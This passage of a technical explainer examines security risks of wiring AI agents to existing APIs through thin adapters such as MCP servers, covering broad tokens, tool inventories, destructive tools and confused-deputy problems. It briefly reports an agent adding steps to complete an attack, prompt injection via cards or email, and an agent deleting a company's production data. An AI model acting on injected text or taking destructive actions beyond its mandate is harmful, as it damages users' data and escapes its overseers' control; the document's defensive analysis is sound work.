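# Security risks of connecting AI agents to existing systems through thin adapters

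## Existing APIs, adapters and the permissions they carry

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out in other systems, for instance by sending an email or changing a customer's record. Many of those systems already have an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other programs can request. Engineers designed most of these APIs for apps with a person at the screen, scripts and conventional programs, before anyone expected a language model to call them. The quick way to connect an agent is to leave the API unchanged and put a thin adapter in front of it. The adapter is a small program that turns the agent's request into an API call and returns the answer, adding little or no logic of its own.

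The API accepts the adapter's calls only with a valid credential, so the adapter usually holds one. That credential often permits far more than any single request needs, and much of the risk in these connections comes from the excess permissions.

Companies are connecting agents to their APIs anyway. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes API tools. A quarter of the organizations had agents calling their APIs in production. Only 13.2% said their APIs were ready for agents, and respondents decided for themselves what "ready" meant.

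### MCP and other adapters

The best-known standard for building such an adapter is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications use to find and call outside tools. A tool is one named operation, with a description and a list of inputs for the model to read. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes MCP as more widely adopted than its rivals and notes that tools are often, but not always, wrappers around existing web APIs.

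An MCP connection involves three pieces of software. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. An MCP client inside the host manages the connection. The MCP server is a separate program that offers the tools and carries out the calls. A server can run on the user's own laptop, where the host starts it and trusts it, or at a network address. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a remote server needs the same defences as any other web application.

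Anthropic released MCP as open source on November 25, 2024, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026. Download counts include automated installs, so they don't reliably indicate the number of live connections. The directory described in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) had a little over 950 servers.

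Each revision of the protocol has a date for a name, which Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* page defines as the last day on which the maintainers made backwards-incompatible changes. There have been five:

- **2024-11-05**, the launch version. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes its original setting as one AI application talking to a server process on the same machine.
- **2025-03-26**, with a new transport for remote servers and, in the change list from Model Context Protocol (2025), annotations that mark a tool as read-only or destructive.
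- **2025-06-18**, with structured output and "elicitation", a way for a server to ask the user for input.
- **2025-11-25**, with experimental support for long-running tasks.
- **2026-07-28**, the current one, which abolished sessions, so that each request travels on its own.

Several of these also changed the authorization rules. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets March 30, 2027 as the target for the next revision.

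A thin adapter can also be a plugin that gives the model descriptions of API operations inside one application. Another form is a command-line wrapper, which lets the agent run the same terminal program an engineer would use, under whatever login the engineer left on the machine. Zhou and colleagues interpret Anthropic's recent deployment guidance as favouring command-line workflows and "skills" built into the application for local work, and MCP for remote services. All of these raise the same question about permissions, because in each the model picks an operation that runs under somebody's credential.

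### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "create a card on my project board" into an assistant connected to Trello, Atlassian's task-board service. A Trello board contains lists of cards. The user knows which board they mean and why they want the card, but they haven't named a list and have probably never seen Trello's identifier for the board.

The host sends the sentence to the model, along with the rest of the conversation and descriptions of the available tools. The model has only this text, and the Trello credential usually stays with the server. The model can't create the card straight away because Trello's API creates each card on a particular list. So it requests the user's boards, picks the one whose name fits best, requests that board's lists and picks one. Counting the call that creates the card, the sentence has probably led to three calls, all chosen by the model.

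For each call, the model writes a tool name and arguments, and the host either runs the call or first asks the user to approve it. The MCP client then sends a message to the server. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), every request under the current revision carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. This identity is that of the software, not the user. The sample message in the announcement includes an application name and version number, but not the user's name or prompt. A remote server that requires a login also receives a token for the person who logged in.

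The server receives the arguments but not the conversation, builds the matching API request and attaches a credential. Glama's *Atlassian Trello MCP Server* listing describes a community-built adapter where whoever installs the server enters a Trello key and token in its settings, and the server uses them from then on.

Trello's API receives a request to create a card on a given list. The request's key identifies the application, and its token belongs to one Trello user, as Atlassian's *API Introduction* explains. If that user may write to that list, the API creates the card and records their name in its history. The API returns the new card's data, the server passes it back, and the model outputs a message telling the user that the card exists. Unless the host also displays the call, that message is the user's only evidence of what happened.

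This matters little for a card, but it matters for a payment or a deletion, because the API receives only part of the call's authorization context. That context is the set of facts needed to decide whether to allow the call: who asked, for what task, on which resource and with whose consent. The user could have supplied all four, but the API receives only the resource and the token's owner, who stands in for whoever asked. It doesn't receive the task, and the only consent on record is whatever the owner agreed to when they created the token, perhaps a year earlier.

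An adapter with one stored token does not distinguish between the agent software and the user. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a checkpoint that makes this distinction when it approves or refuses agents' calls. The agent software logs in with its own token, which never represents a user, and the checkpoint accepts a user's identity only from a message it can verify cryptographically.

### Tokens, scopes and service accounts

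The API makes two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do and to which objects. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of how agents change attacks on websites, stresses that tying a call to a user's identity only takes care of authentication. The service still needs authorization rules for individual objects.

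An access token is a string that proves to an API that its holder may act. Anyone who holds it can usually use it, so Atlassian's *Get started with Trello's REST API* advises treating it like a password. A token is a little safer, because it doesn't reveal the user's password and the user can cancel it without changing that password. But the token in the tutorial gives broad access, as a password would. Until the user disables it, its holder can read and change all of the user's boards, including any the user joins later, and comment under the user's name.

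A scope is the set of resources and operations that a token permits. Trello's older tokens had three broad scopes (read, write and account), and by default Atlassian's library for add-ons requested a token that never expires. In *RFC-89* (2025), a public proposal to replace this system, Atlassian acknowledged that the scopes were very coarse and that nobody could restrict a token to one workspace, a team's group of boards. The proposed scopes are finer, but a program that only adds cards would still get permission to delete cards, lists and entire boards, because one scope covers all of these operations.

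The replacement uses OAuth 2.0, the current version of the standard that lets a user give one program limited access to their account with another. The program sends the user to the service's own site, where the user signs in, sees what access the program is requesting, and agrees or refuses. If the user agrees, the program receives a token and never handles the password. Trello's older procedure worked in roughly the same way, and the new one mostly adds limits. Atlassian proposed access tokens that expire after an hour, with a longer-lived "refresh" token for obtaining new ones. It extended the refresh token's life from 30 days to 90 after developers objected that 30 was too short. Atlassian (2026) announced OAuth 2.0 for Trello on September 15, 2026.

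The choice of adapter matters as much as the choice of token. Two Trello servers would look the same to a user who asks for a card, but they give an agent different access. Atlassian's *Connect Trello to AI Assistants with Trello MCP* describes the official server, which uses OAuth, is limited to the one workspace the user authorizes, and can archive cards but can't permanently delete them. PyPI's *trellio-mcp* page describes a community server that stores a token and offers "full access to the Trello API".

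Some credentials belong to a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. Sim, which makes software for AI workflows, recommends creating a dedicated bot account for Trello and inviting it to the relevant boards, so that the credential keeps working when an employee leaves. This also limits the agent to boards that somebody chose. But all the agent's requests then reach Trello from the same bot account, whoever asked for them.

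### What an API could assume about its callers

An API can check the token and the form of a request, but it mostly leaves the caller to judge whether the request is sensible. That was reasonable when the callers were apps and scripts, because someone had exercised judgement before the call arrived. In an app, a person pressed a button. South treats clicks, form entries and menu choices as a clear and auditable grant of intent. Someone who presses "delete board" has very likely decided to delete the board. In a script, a programmer fixed the calls in advance, colleagues could review them, and the script followed the same rules on every run.

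A model that chooses API calls at run time has to infer from its instructions what the user has authorized. Those instructions may be a vague sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. Nobody can review the sequence of calls beforehand, because it doesn't exist until the model produces it.

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, list five assumptions that fail at this point:

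- The caller knows the exact parameters.
- The response is data for a screen to display.
- One request is enough.
- The user's permissions are the right permissions for the call.
- A numeric status code is an adequate description of an error.

Pan and Hou are arguing for their own replacement design, which they run across 85 tools in one commercial system. The points about display data and status codes seem to bear more on how well an agent works than on how safe it is. The other points have fairly direct security consequences.

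API calls need exact parameters, such as a board's identifier in Trello. When a user clicks a board on Trello's website, the site sends the right identifier. A model has to match a phrase like "my project board" to an identifier by reading board names, and it may pick the wrong one if two names are similar. The API can't detect the mistake, because the identifier is valid and the token covers both boards.

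The assumption about permissions probably matters most. People hold more permissions than they use. An employee who could delete every board in a workspace doesn't, because they know what the boards are for. An agent with that employee's token can delete the same boards but lacks that knowledge. Pan and Hou want a second layer of permissions that limits the tool independently of the user. Many companies don't have this yet. In the Postman survey, three in ten respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as any other API client.

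*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what agents can do, warns that a sequence of individually permitted calls can produce an impermissible outcome. For example, a company may allow an agent to read a customer list and to send email, but not want it to email the list to someone. Agents can also add steps of their own. In one case in *The Agent in the Middle*, a request left out calls that an attack needed, and the agent added them and completed the attack. This single case doesn't show how often that happens.

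*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) warns that models may retry a call after a temporary failure or an ambiguous result. If the first attempt succeeded, the retry creates a second card or refund. The paper's solution is to make every action idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Scripts have this problem too, but a programmer decides in advance when a script should retry, while a model decides each time.

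Not all of this is new. An agent's API call still specifies an operation and its arguments, so the service can authenticate the caller, validate the inputs and keep a record. *World-Acting Systems* rightly counts this as an advantage over having agents click through a graphical interface. South regards an agent as one more client application, for which existing OAuth practice works well inside a single organization while the user is present. But the service cannot tell from any of these checks why the agent made a call.

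MCP doesn't recover it either. Pan and Hou observe that the protocol treats every tool as a black box and leaves authorization to whoever implements it. They go a little too far in describing a tool call as a single exchange, because servers have been able to ask the user for a confirmation or a missing value since June 2025. But a developer has to program the server to ask, and a thin adapter by definition has little such logic.

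### The confused deputy

Programs that act for others under their own permissions caused trouble long before language models. The systems architect Norman Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was also meant to write statistics on language feature use to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

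No component had malfunctioned, and Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the compiler got its extra licence.

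Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, but had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities instead, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user never had one.

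The compiler's licence is a case of ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it can perform any permitted action just by naming an object and an operation. The permission comes from the program's identity or role, not from the request. An MCP server with one stored Trello token works this way. Any caller can supply a board identifier, the server attaches the token, and the call succeeds if the token's owner could have made it, regardless of who sent the request. A filter for dangerous identifiers inside the server would have the same problem as Hardy's list of sensitive files.

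At Tymshare, a user had to type the name of the billing file, but an agent gets its arguments from a model, which may have taken them from anything it has read, including documents by strangers. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker might put this text in an email, a web page or a comment on a card, and doesn't need an account on the system that the agent then calls.

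## Listing what an adapter lets the agent do

The damage that an injected instruction or a mistake by the model can do depends on which operations the agent can call. A review therefore starts by listing, for every tool on the server, the API operation behind it, the credential the server attaches, and whether the call reads, writes or deletes. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) similarly advises anyone adopting a third-party server to check which operations it offers rather than assume they match those of the product it wraps.

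### Making the inventory

MCP has a standard request that returns a server's tools with their descriptions and inputs. The reviewer should start from the running server's response, because a README can be out of date. For example, Glama's *railway-mcp* listing covers a community-built server for Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. The README reproduced there includes a tool for deploying a database that is missing from Glama's own list of the server's 38 tools.

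Finding the operation behind each tool takes more work, but a reviewer can copy the tracing procedure used in *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025). It starts where the code registers a tool, goes to the function that handles it, and follows the calls from there to the first request that leaves the program. The destination of that request shows which API the tool uses. Two servers in the paper's sample, for the automation services Make and Pipedream, generate their tools from each user's settings. For a server like that, the reviewer has to request the tool list using the account the agent will use.

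Some tools need more than one operation in their row. For example, the tool for managing repository notifications in GitHub's official server reads, changes or deletes the subscription, depending on its input. A reviewer who stopped at the first operation in the code could easily record the tool as read-only.

The credential column often has the same entry in every row because many servers use one token for every request. It's still worth filling in because it shows when a harmless-looking read runs under a token that could delete the account's data.

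None of the obvious shortcuts for filling in the last column (read, write or delete) works well. The most obvious is to rely on the annotations that mark a server's tools as read-only or destructive, but these are only hints. A server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so client software must distrust the marks unless it trusts the server. A tool with no marks counts as possibly destructive, according to a post on annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026), which is a sensible default.

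Most tools have no useful annotations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, sent the standard list request to 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026, and 4,838 of them returned a total of 98,291 tools. The "destructive" field was present on 65.8% of tools, but it has no meaning on a tool that is also marked read-only. Only 12.9% had annotations that settled whether a change was destructive, and 3.1% declared that it was. One publisher supplied 45% of all the tools, but excluding it hardly changes the 12.9% and 3.1% figures. In a separate sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations of any kind on 325 of 1,856 tools.

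Searching for words like "delete" doesn't work much better. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, wrote a program that flagged tools by the verbs in their names, their annotations, their descriptions and any confirmation code. To check it, they listed all 1,519 tools in 40 code repositories, of which 319 were destructive. The program had flagged only 54 of those 319 and had failed to find 131 at all, often because they came from framework wrappers or tables that generate tools. They define "destructive" broadly, as able to irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models did the labelling and sometimes counted reversible actions as destructive, so 319 is probably somewhat high. Even so, the program left far too many destructive tools unflagged for a keyword search to replace reading the code.

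A tool's description can also mislead. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose whether a tool changes data, sends data to outside services or has auxiliary functions. A reviewer has to compare the description with the code to know whether the developer has disclosed these things.

The community Railway server shows what a finished inventory looks like. Going by the descriptions of its 38 tools, 16 read, 15 create or change something, six delete, and one replaces the credential. All of them use a single token, which the README describes as giving full access to the account. These are some of the rows:

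| Tool | Effect | Worth recording |
|---|---|---|
| `project_list` | Reads | Covers every project in the account |
| `list_service_variables` | Reads | Variables often contain passwords; the README promises masking, which the reviewer should confirm in the code |
| `variable_set` | Writes | Can replace an existing value |
| `volume_delete` | Deletes | Removes stored data |
| `project_delete` | Deletes | Removes a project and all its resources |
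| `configure_api_token` | Replaces the credential | The user can paste a token into the chat, where the model reads it |

Read and write access are easy to underrate. A read can reveal a password that works elsewhere, and a write can destroy the value it replaces.

The list should cover every server connected to the same agent, because tools that are harmless separately can do harm together, like the customer list and the email tool in the earlier example.

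Tools that act on outside systems also make up a growing share of MCP tool use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, classified 177,436 public MCP tools and estimated their use from downloads. The share rose from 27% at MCP's launch in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. These tools have no fixed operation, so whoever fills in their rows can only write that the agent may do anything the login permits.

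### What official servers expose

Mastouri and colleagues did most of this work for 116 servers while studying how developers build MCP servers on REST APIs. In these common web APIs, each operation combines an address with an HTTP method such as GET or DELETE.

The study started with the 345 entries in Anthropic's catalogue of official servers as of July 31, 2025. It excluded entries without real source code, companies without a public REST API, and repositories with fewer than ten GitHub stars. The remaining servers are mature and come from an official list, so the results may not apply to community-built servers or to those that companies write for themselves.

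Two of the researchers traced each server independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), and a third then helped settle the remaining disagreements. After they set aside Make and Pipedream, 114 servers remained. Every tool called the company's REST API in 87 of these, and some tools did in another 14, so 88.6% were fully or partly REST-backed. The sample included only companies that already had a REST API, which makes the high share less surprising. The other 13 servers used alternatives such as a direct database connection or GraphQL, a different style of API.

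The remaining percentages refer to the 87 fully REST-backed servers:

- 80 of them (92%) were bare wrappers, with only routine extras such as logging in, fetching further pages of results and handling errors.
- 64 (73.6%) had no setting for switching individual tools off. The 23 that did were larger, with a median of 35 tools against 16.
- 42 (48.3%) used an API key, a fixed string that works much like the tokens described earlier. Only nine used OAuth.

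A single tool with extra logic was enough to exclude a server from the "bare" group, so a loose definition doesn't explain the 92%. Of the seven excluded servers, three had controls such as caching, rate limits or response cleaning, and caching adds little security. For nearly all of these servers, the API's own checks are therefore the main limit on what a tool call can do.

The same study shows that a thin adapter usually gives the agent only part of the API. For the 42 servers whose company also published a machine-readable description of its API, the study compared the operations in the API with those the server exposed. The median server exposed 19% of the operations, and five servers exposed all of them. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations and its server had 51 tools, while Slack's API has more than 200 methods and its server had eight tools. Servers for large APIs exposed a much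 smaller share, with a median of 6% for APIs with more than 300 operations, compared with 68% for those with up to 25.

The servers also omit some kinds of operation more than others. Mastouri and colleagues sorted operations by HTTP method and reported the share of each kind that the servers exposed. Multiplying the two gives approximate counts:

| Kind of operation | In the 42 APIs | Share exposed | Exposed operations |
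|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read (GET) | 3,418 | 19.4% | about 663 |
| Write (POST, PUT or PATCH) | 2,679 | 10.9% | about 293 |
| Delete (DELETE) | 867 | 6.6% | about 57 |

The three counts add up to 1,013, the study's total for exposed operations. Deletions make up about 12% of the operations in the APIs but under 6% of those agents can reach. Around a third of the reachable operations change or delete something.

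These shares pool all the operations, so a few very large APIs dominate them. When each API counts equally, the servers exposed an average of 20.4% of deletions across the 32 APIs that have any DELETE operations, and 38.2% of reads across all 42 APIs. Deletions may therefore be less rare in a server for a small API than the pooled figure of 6.6% suggests.

The servers exposed an even smaller share of the operations that control access. They exposed 5.7% of the operations for roles and permissions (about 12) and 5.5% of those for authentication (about 11). They also exposed 11 operations for managing keys, though some operations may fall into more than one group. One of these could matter more than dozens of read operations, because a tool that can create a key or change a role may let the agent give itself permissions that appear nowhere else in the inventory.

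Mastouri and colleagues conclude that developers deliberately choose what to expose. The pattern is certainly too uneven to be due to chance, but it doesn't show why developers made those choices. A developer might leave out permission settings, for example, because users seldom ask an assistant to change them.

The counts are also slightly imprecise. The researchers matched tools to operations by hand for ten servers and used GPT-4.1 for the rest. On the ten hand-matched servers, the model found 84% of the right operations for the average tool, and 90% of its matches were correct. The true number of exposed operations is probably slightly higher than 1,013.

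### Deletions that the count misses

A bigger problem with the figure of 57 is that the study counts an operation as destructive only if it uses the HTTP method DELETE. Using DELETE for deletions is a convention, and an API can also delete a record in response to a POST request. The table above would count that operation as a write, along with a PUT request that overwrites a file.

The HTTP method is almost useless for telling what a GraphQL request does. A GraphQL client usually sends all its requests to a single address by POST, and the operation is specified in the request text. Reading a customer's name and deleting the customer therefore usually use the same method and address. Mastouri and colleagues class GraphQL as a non-REST mechanism, so none of the 42 servers relies on it entirely.

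So 57 is best read as the number of exposed DELETE operations and the minimum number of operations that destroy data. Yao and colleagues judge a call by what it can do, which suits an inventory better. This takes longer because somebody has to work out what each operation does from the API's documentation or a test account.

### A community tool that deletes a volume

The method-based count would miss the `volume_delete` tool on the community Railway server, for example. A volume is storage that survives when an application restarts, and it often contains a database. Glama's *volume_delete* listing, for a copy of this server, includes the tool's full code.

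The tool takes one input, the identifier of a volume. The handler passes it through two other functions, the second of which sends Railway a GraphQL request to delete that volume. If Railway reports success, the tool returns a message saying so. The handler in Glama's listing of the original server does the same.

Several checks are absent from this code:

- It doesn't look up the volume first, so it can't tell a production database from a test one.
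- It doesn't check whether an application is still using the volume.
- It doesn't check for a backup.
- It neither shows the user what is about to disappear nor asks for confirmation.
- The tool has no annotations, so a host that relies on them has only the cautious default to go on.

The description does include an instruction to back up the data first with a tool called `volume_backup`, but the server's list of 38 tools doesn't include it. Even if it did, the handler would run the deletion whether or not the model had backed up the data.

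The tool works as described, and a scan for the code flaws common in community servers might well find nothing. Glama rates the quality of the description five out of five for stating the tool's purpose and four out of five for disclosing its behaviour. These scores measure how well the text helps a model choose and use the tool, not whether the deletion is safe.

The missing checks are more serious because the token gives full access to the account, so a wrong identifier could belong to any volume the account can delete. In 2026, for example, an agent used Railway's API to delete production data belonging to the software company PocketOS.

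An adapter can include more safeguards. According to Railway's documentation, the version of its official server that runs on the user's machine marks destructive tools and returns a preview before it requires a "confirm" value. This is an improvement, mainly because the preview gives the model and the user a chance to notice a mistake. Yao and colleagues would still not count the "confirm" value as human approval, because the model can set it.

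### One tool per endpoint, a curated set or task-level tools

Railway's API is also useful for comparing designs, because developers have wrapped it in different ways. The community server has 38 tools. An extended version, *Railway MCP Server*, advertises more than 146 and "comprehensive API coverage". An early README for the official server lists 13, and the current remote version has about 60. If a reviewer approves "the Railway connection" without naming the server and version, it is unclear which tools the agent is allowed to use.

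The simplest design gives each API operation (or endpoint) its own tool. In the study of official servers, 89.8% of the matched tools corresponded to exactly one operation. With this design, the inventory is easy to write because each row lists one operation that the API's documentation already describes. The tools also take little work to build. Mastouri and colleagues built a generator that turns an API description into a server, and it made a tool from each of the 255 operations in Trello's description. All 55 of the Trello tools they tried worked.

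A generator run this way includes every operation, even those that delete data or change permission settings. Models also choose tools less well when they have many to choose from. Mastouri and colleagues cite tests in which performance fell by between 7% and 85% as the number of tools grew. Choosing the wrong deletion may lose data, rather than just wasting a call as a wrong read would.

The generator can also shorten its tool list by dropping kinds of operation that official servers mostly omit, including deletions, and by merging some pairs of reads. Across 77 APIs, this cut the number of tools from 8,890 to 6,768. But it drops an operation only if every label on it belongs to an omitted kind. A deletion that is also labeled as data storage would stay, so this is not a reliable safety filter.

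In a curated set, a person has chosen which operations the agent needs. If the server has no tool for deleting a volume, injected text can't make the server delete one. This protects the volume only while the agent has no other route to the API, such as a terminal on a machine where the token is stored. The drawbacks are the work of choosing operations and the risk that users who need a missing one will install a larger server to get it.

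The selection of tools can also change without the reviewer noticing. Railway wrote in its early README that the server "doesn't include destructive actions by design". Even then, the server had a tool for setting environment variables, which presumably could replace existing values. Railway has since deprecated that package. The current remote server has tools that delete backups and drop database indexes, and the local one can remove volumes. An inventory therefore needs a version and a date, and the reviewer has to repeat it when the server changes.

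If a server lets the operator switch tools off, the operator can choose which tools the agent gets, but few seem to use such settings. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, and Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users use it.

Task-level tools go further and package a whole job. In the Trello example, the model chose the board and the list. A task-level tool could fix both in its code and leave the model to supply only the card's text. This restores some of the judgement a programmer used to exercise when writing a script. It also lets the developer add checks that span several calls. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, the total is over budget, and the agent can cancel only the hotel. A single trip-booking tool could add up the prices before buying anything.

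Tools that coordinate several calls to produce one result need more code, which someone has to write, test and review. One approval from the user may also cover several calls, and a failure halfway through can leave the job partly done. Perhaps for these reasons, only four of the 87 REST-backed servers had such tools.

A curated set of tools that excludes deletions seems the best default for a first connection. Task-level tools are worth the extra work for jobs that are both frequent and likely to cause serious harm if done wrong. One tool per endpoint is defensible when the API is small or the token's permissions are narrow, but hard to justify when the token covers a whole account.

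Some tools that look task-level actually call a second agent. Railway's `railway-agent` passes a request in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent, which can then debug or reconfigure services. Railway includes it among the tools whose actions users should review most carefully. A reviewer can't list the operations it will perform in advance, because the second agent chooses them at run time. The reviewer can still record the access that agent has, and users who connect through OAuth can limit that access to chosen workspaces and projects.

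## Checking whose permission each call uses

The inventory shows which credential the server attaches to each call, but not whether the person who asked could have made the same call themselves. The API usually can't check this either. If the credential belongs to a bot account or to the colleague who set up the adapter, everyone who uses the agent gets that account's permissions.

### How authorization context gets lost

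Programs have long called APIs on people's behalf. A company's expenses website, for example, may call a payroll API for the employees who use it. The website keeps a login session for each employee, so its programmers can make it send that employee's identity with every request.

MCP servers often don't work this way. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the language model between the user and the server. The model is often a stateless service run by another company, so the server can't rely on it to keep a user's identity and pass it on. Developers therefore have the user authorize the server once, save the result, and use it for whatever calls arrive next. Huang and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in MCP's specification, which lets a server reuse an authorization but leaves developers to decide whose calls may use it.

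They call the resulting failure caller identity confusion. The server cannot determine which caller is using a permission granted earlier. This can happen without a stolen password or token because the server already holds a valid credential.

The user's identity has to reach the server separately from the model's output, in a form the server can verify, as it does with the aiAuthZ checkpoint described earlier. Adding an input such as "user email" to each tool doesn't solve the problem, because the model would fill in that input too.

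If one person runs a server on their own laptop with their own token, the caller and the token's owner are the same, so the API at least applies the right person's permissions. If a second caller uses the same server and token, the API still applies the owner's permissions. That caller could be a colleague, another agent on the same machine, a scheduled script, or a stranger who can reach the server's network address.

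### Three ways to hold the credential

Suppose 40 employees share one assistant connected to the company's Trello boards, and a card with a customer's private details appears on a board that outside contractors can read. Trello's history shows which account created the card, but how much that helps identify the employee responsible depends on the credential the assistant uses.

With a shared service account, Trello can check whether the bot may write to the contractors' board, but not whether the employee may, because it never receives the employee's identity. A bot that serves 40 people also needs access to every board that any of them uses, so employees can use the agent to reach boards that their own accounts can't open. The adapter could check each employee's permissions itself, but somebody would have to copy the API's rules into it and keep them up to date. The history lists the bot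 as the author of each change, which doesn't show who requested it but also doesn't attribute it to the wrong person. A service account is the sensible choice for a job that isn't done on a particular person's behalf, such as a nightly report.

When an adapter uses a stored user token, Trello applies the permissions of the person who created the token. Everyone who shares the adapter gets that person's access, including to boards the owner joins later. The history lists the owner as the person who added a card, though the owner may have had no part in it. This is no better than listing a bot, because an investigator may accept the owner's name and stop looking.

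A token issued for one user and one service avoids most of these problems. Each employee signs in and consents, and the server attaches the token of the employee whose request it is handling. Trello can then reject a call from an employee who isn't allowed to write to the contractors' board. If it accepts the call, the history shows which employee's session produced it.

| Credential | What the API can check | What its log can later show | What stays unknown |
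|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Whether the bot may act on the resource | The bot's name | Who asked, and for what task |
| Stored user token | Whether the token's owner may act on it | The owner's name, even when someone else asked | Who asked, and for what task |
| Token for one user and one service | Whether that user may act on it | The user and, if each agent registers separately, the agent software | The task, and whether the user or injected text prompted the call |

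An MCP server has two connections to protect, one from the client to the server and one from the server to the API. It can make each employee sign in on the first and still use a single stored token on the second, so that the API receives the same account name for everyone. A README that says the server uses OAuth is therefore not enough to show whether API calls use each employee's permissions or those of a shared account.

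The current MCP rules mostly concern the first connection. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) point out in *Delegation Without Trust* that these rules tie each token to one server, so nobody can reuse it at another. The server needs a separate token for the second connection and can get one through an existing OAuth extension called Token Exchange. It exchanges the user's token for a new one that records that the server is acting on the user's behalf.

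Dantuluri and Sundi also find that MCP has no way to record who delegated to whom when one agent passes work to another. This matters for tools such as Railway's, which hand a request to a second agent. MCP doesn't fully provide delegation records in either of their two comparisons, which makes this finding firmer than the one on audit records, where they rate MCP's support as absent in one comparison and partial in the other. Their findings on MCP come from reading the specification, not from testing servers, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem.

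Knowing which user a call is for doesn't identify the agent software making it. Asana, a maker of project management software, treated every program that used the first version of its MCP connection as a single app called "Asana MCP". The second version lets administrators allow or block each program separately. Asana has since shut down the first version, according to *Asana MCP update*, a notice from Dust, a company that builds on the connection.

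No credential in the table gives the API the agent's reason for making a call, so the host and the adapter need their own logs. A useful log entry records the verified user, the conversation, the tool and its arguments, and an identifier that also appears in the API's log.

### A formal test for borrowed permissions

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the confused deputy problem as a condition that software can check. They write R for the set of permissions in a system. Each member of R is a pair, and the pair (x, y) means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for a logged-in user and both of these hold:

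- (user, target) ∉ R: the user may not access the target.
- (agent, target) ∈ R: the agent may.

In their example, an employee asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to open the HR database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees salaries they couldn't have opened themselves. Requiring the employee to log in doesn't prevent this, because they aren't pretending to be anyone else.

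With a shared service account, the database checks only the agent's permission, which covers the salaries, and returns them. If the agent instead uses a token stored by the HR manager who installed it, the query also succeeds, and the log shows the manager reading the salaries. With the employee's own token, the database checks the employee's permission and refuses the query.

When the server calls an API with a per-user token, the agent has the same permissions as the user, so it can't access anything in that API that the user can't. This holds only if the server picks the right user's token and the API enforces its own rules.

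Most of the framework relies on ideal functions that nobody can yet compute exactly, such as one that identifies which piece of text led a model to an action. The confused deputy condition needs only the user's verified identity and a list of permissions, which ordinary access-control software can handle.

The framework is less clear about how to classify this attack. Siu and colleagues call it a failure of "source authorization", but their formal rule for that property requires only that an instruction come from an authenticated source, and the employee is authenticated. The salary query would violate another of their rules, on data isolation, if it counts as coming from the employee, but not if the text counts as the agent's own. A developer who implements the framework should probably check the two-part condition directly.

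The condition also doesn't cover an agent that follows injected text while using the user's own access. The user is allowed to open the target, so the first half of the condition isn't met, and Siu and colleagues class the case as indirect prompt injection. Dantuluri and Sundi call it a confused deputy, because the agent has legitimate authority and somebody else directs it. If a vendor promises to stop confused deputy attacks, a buyer should therefore ask which of the two problems the product addresses. A per-user token prevents the salary query but does little against injected instructions to do something the user is allowed to do.

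### How many servers check the caller

Huang and colleagues looked for caller identity confusion in the code of 6,137 MCP servers, of which 2,421 were in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. The servers came from two existing research collections, and 5,246 of them had at most about 50 GitHub stars. The study describes three ways in which servers handle authorization:

- The server performs no check and accepts every call.
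- The server obtains authorization once, saves it, and uses it for later calls regardless of who makes them.
- The server ties the authorization to a caller and requires a new one when a different caller appears.

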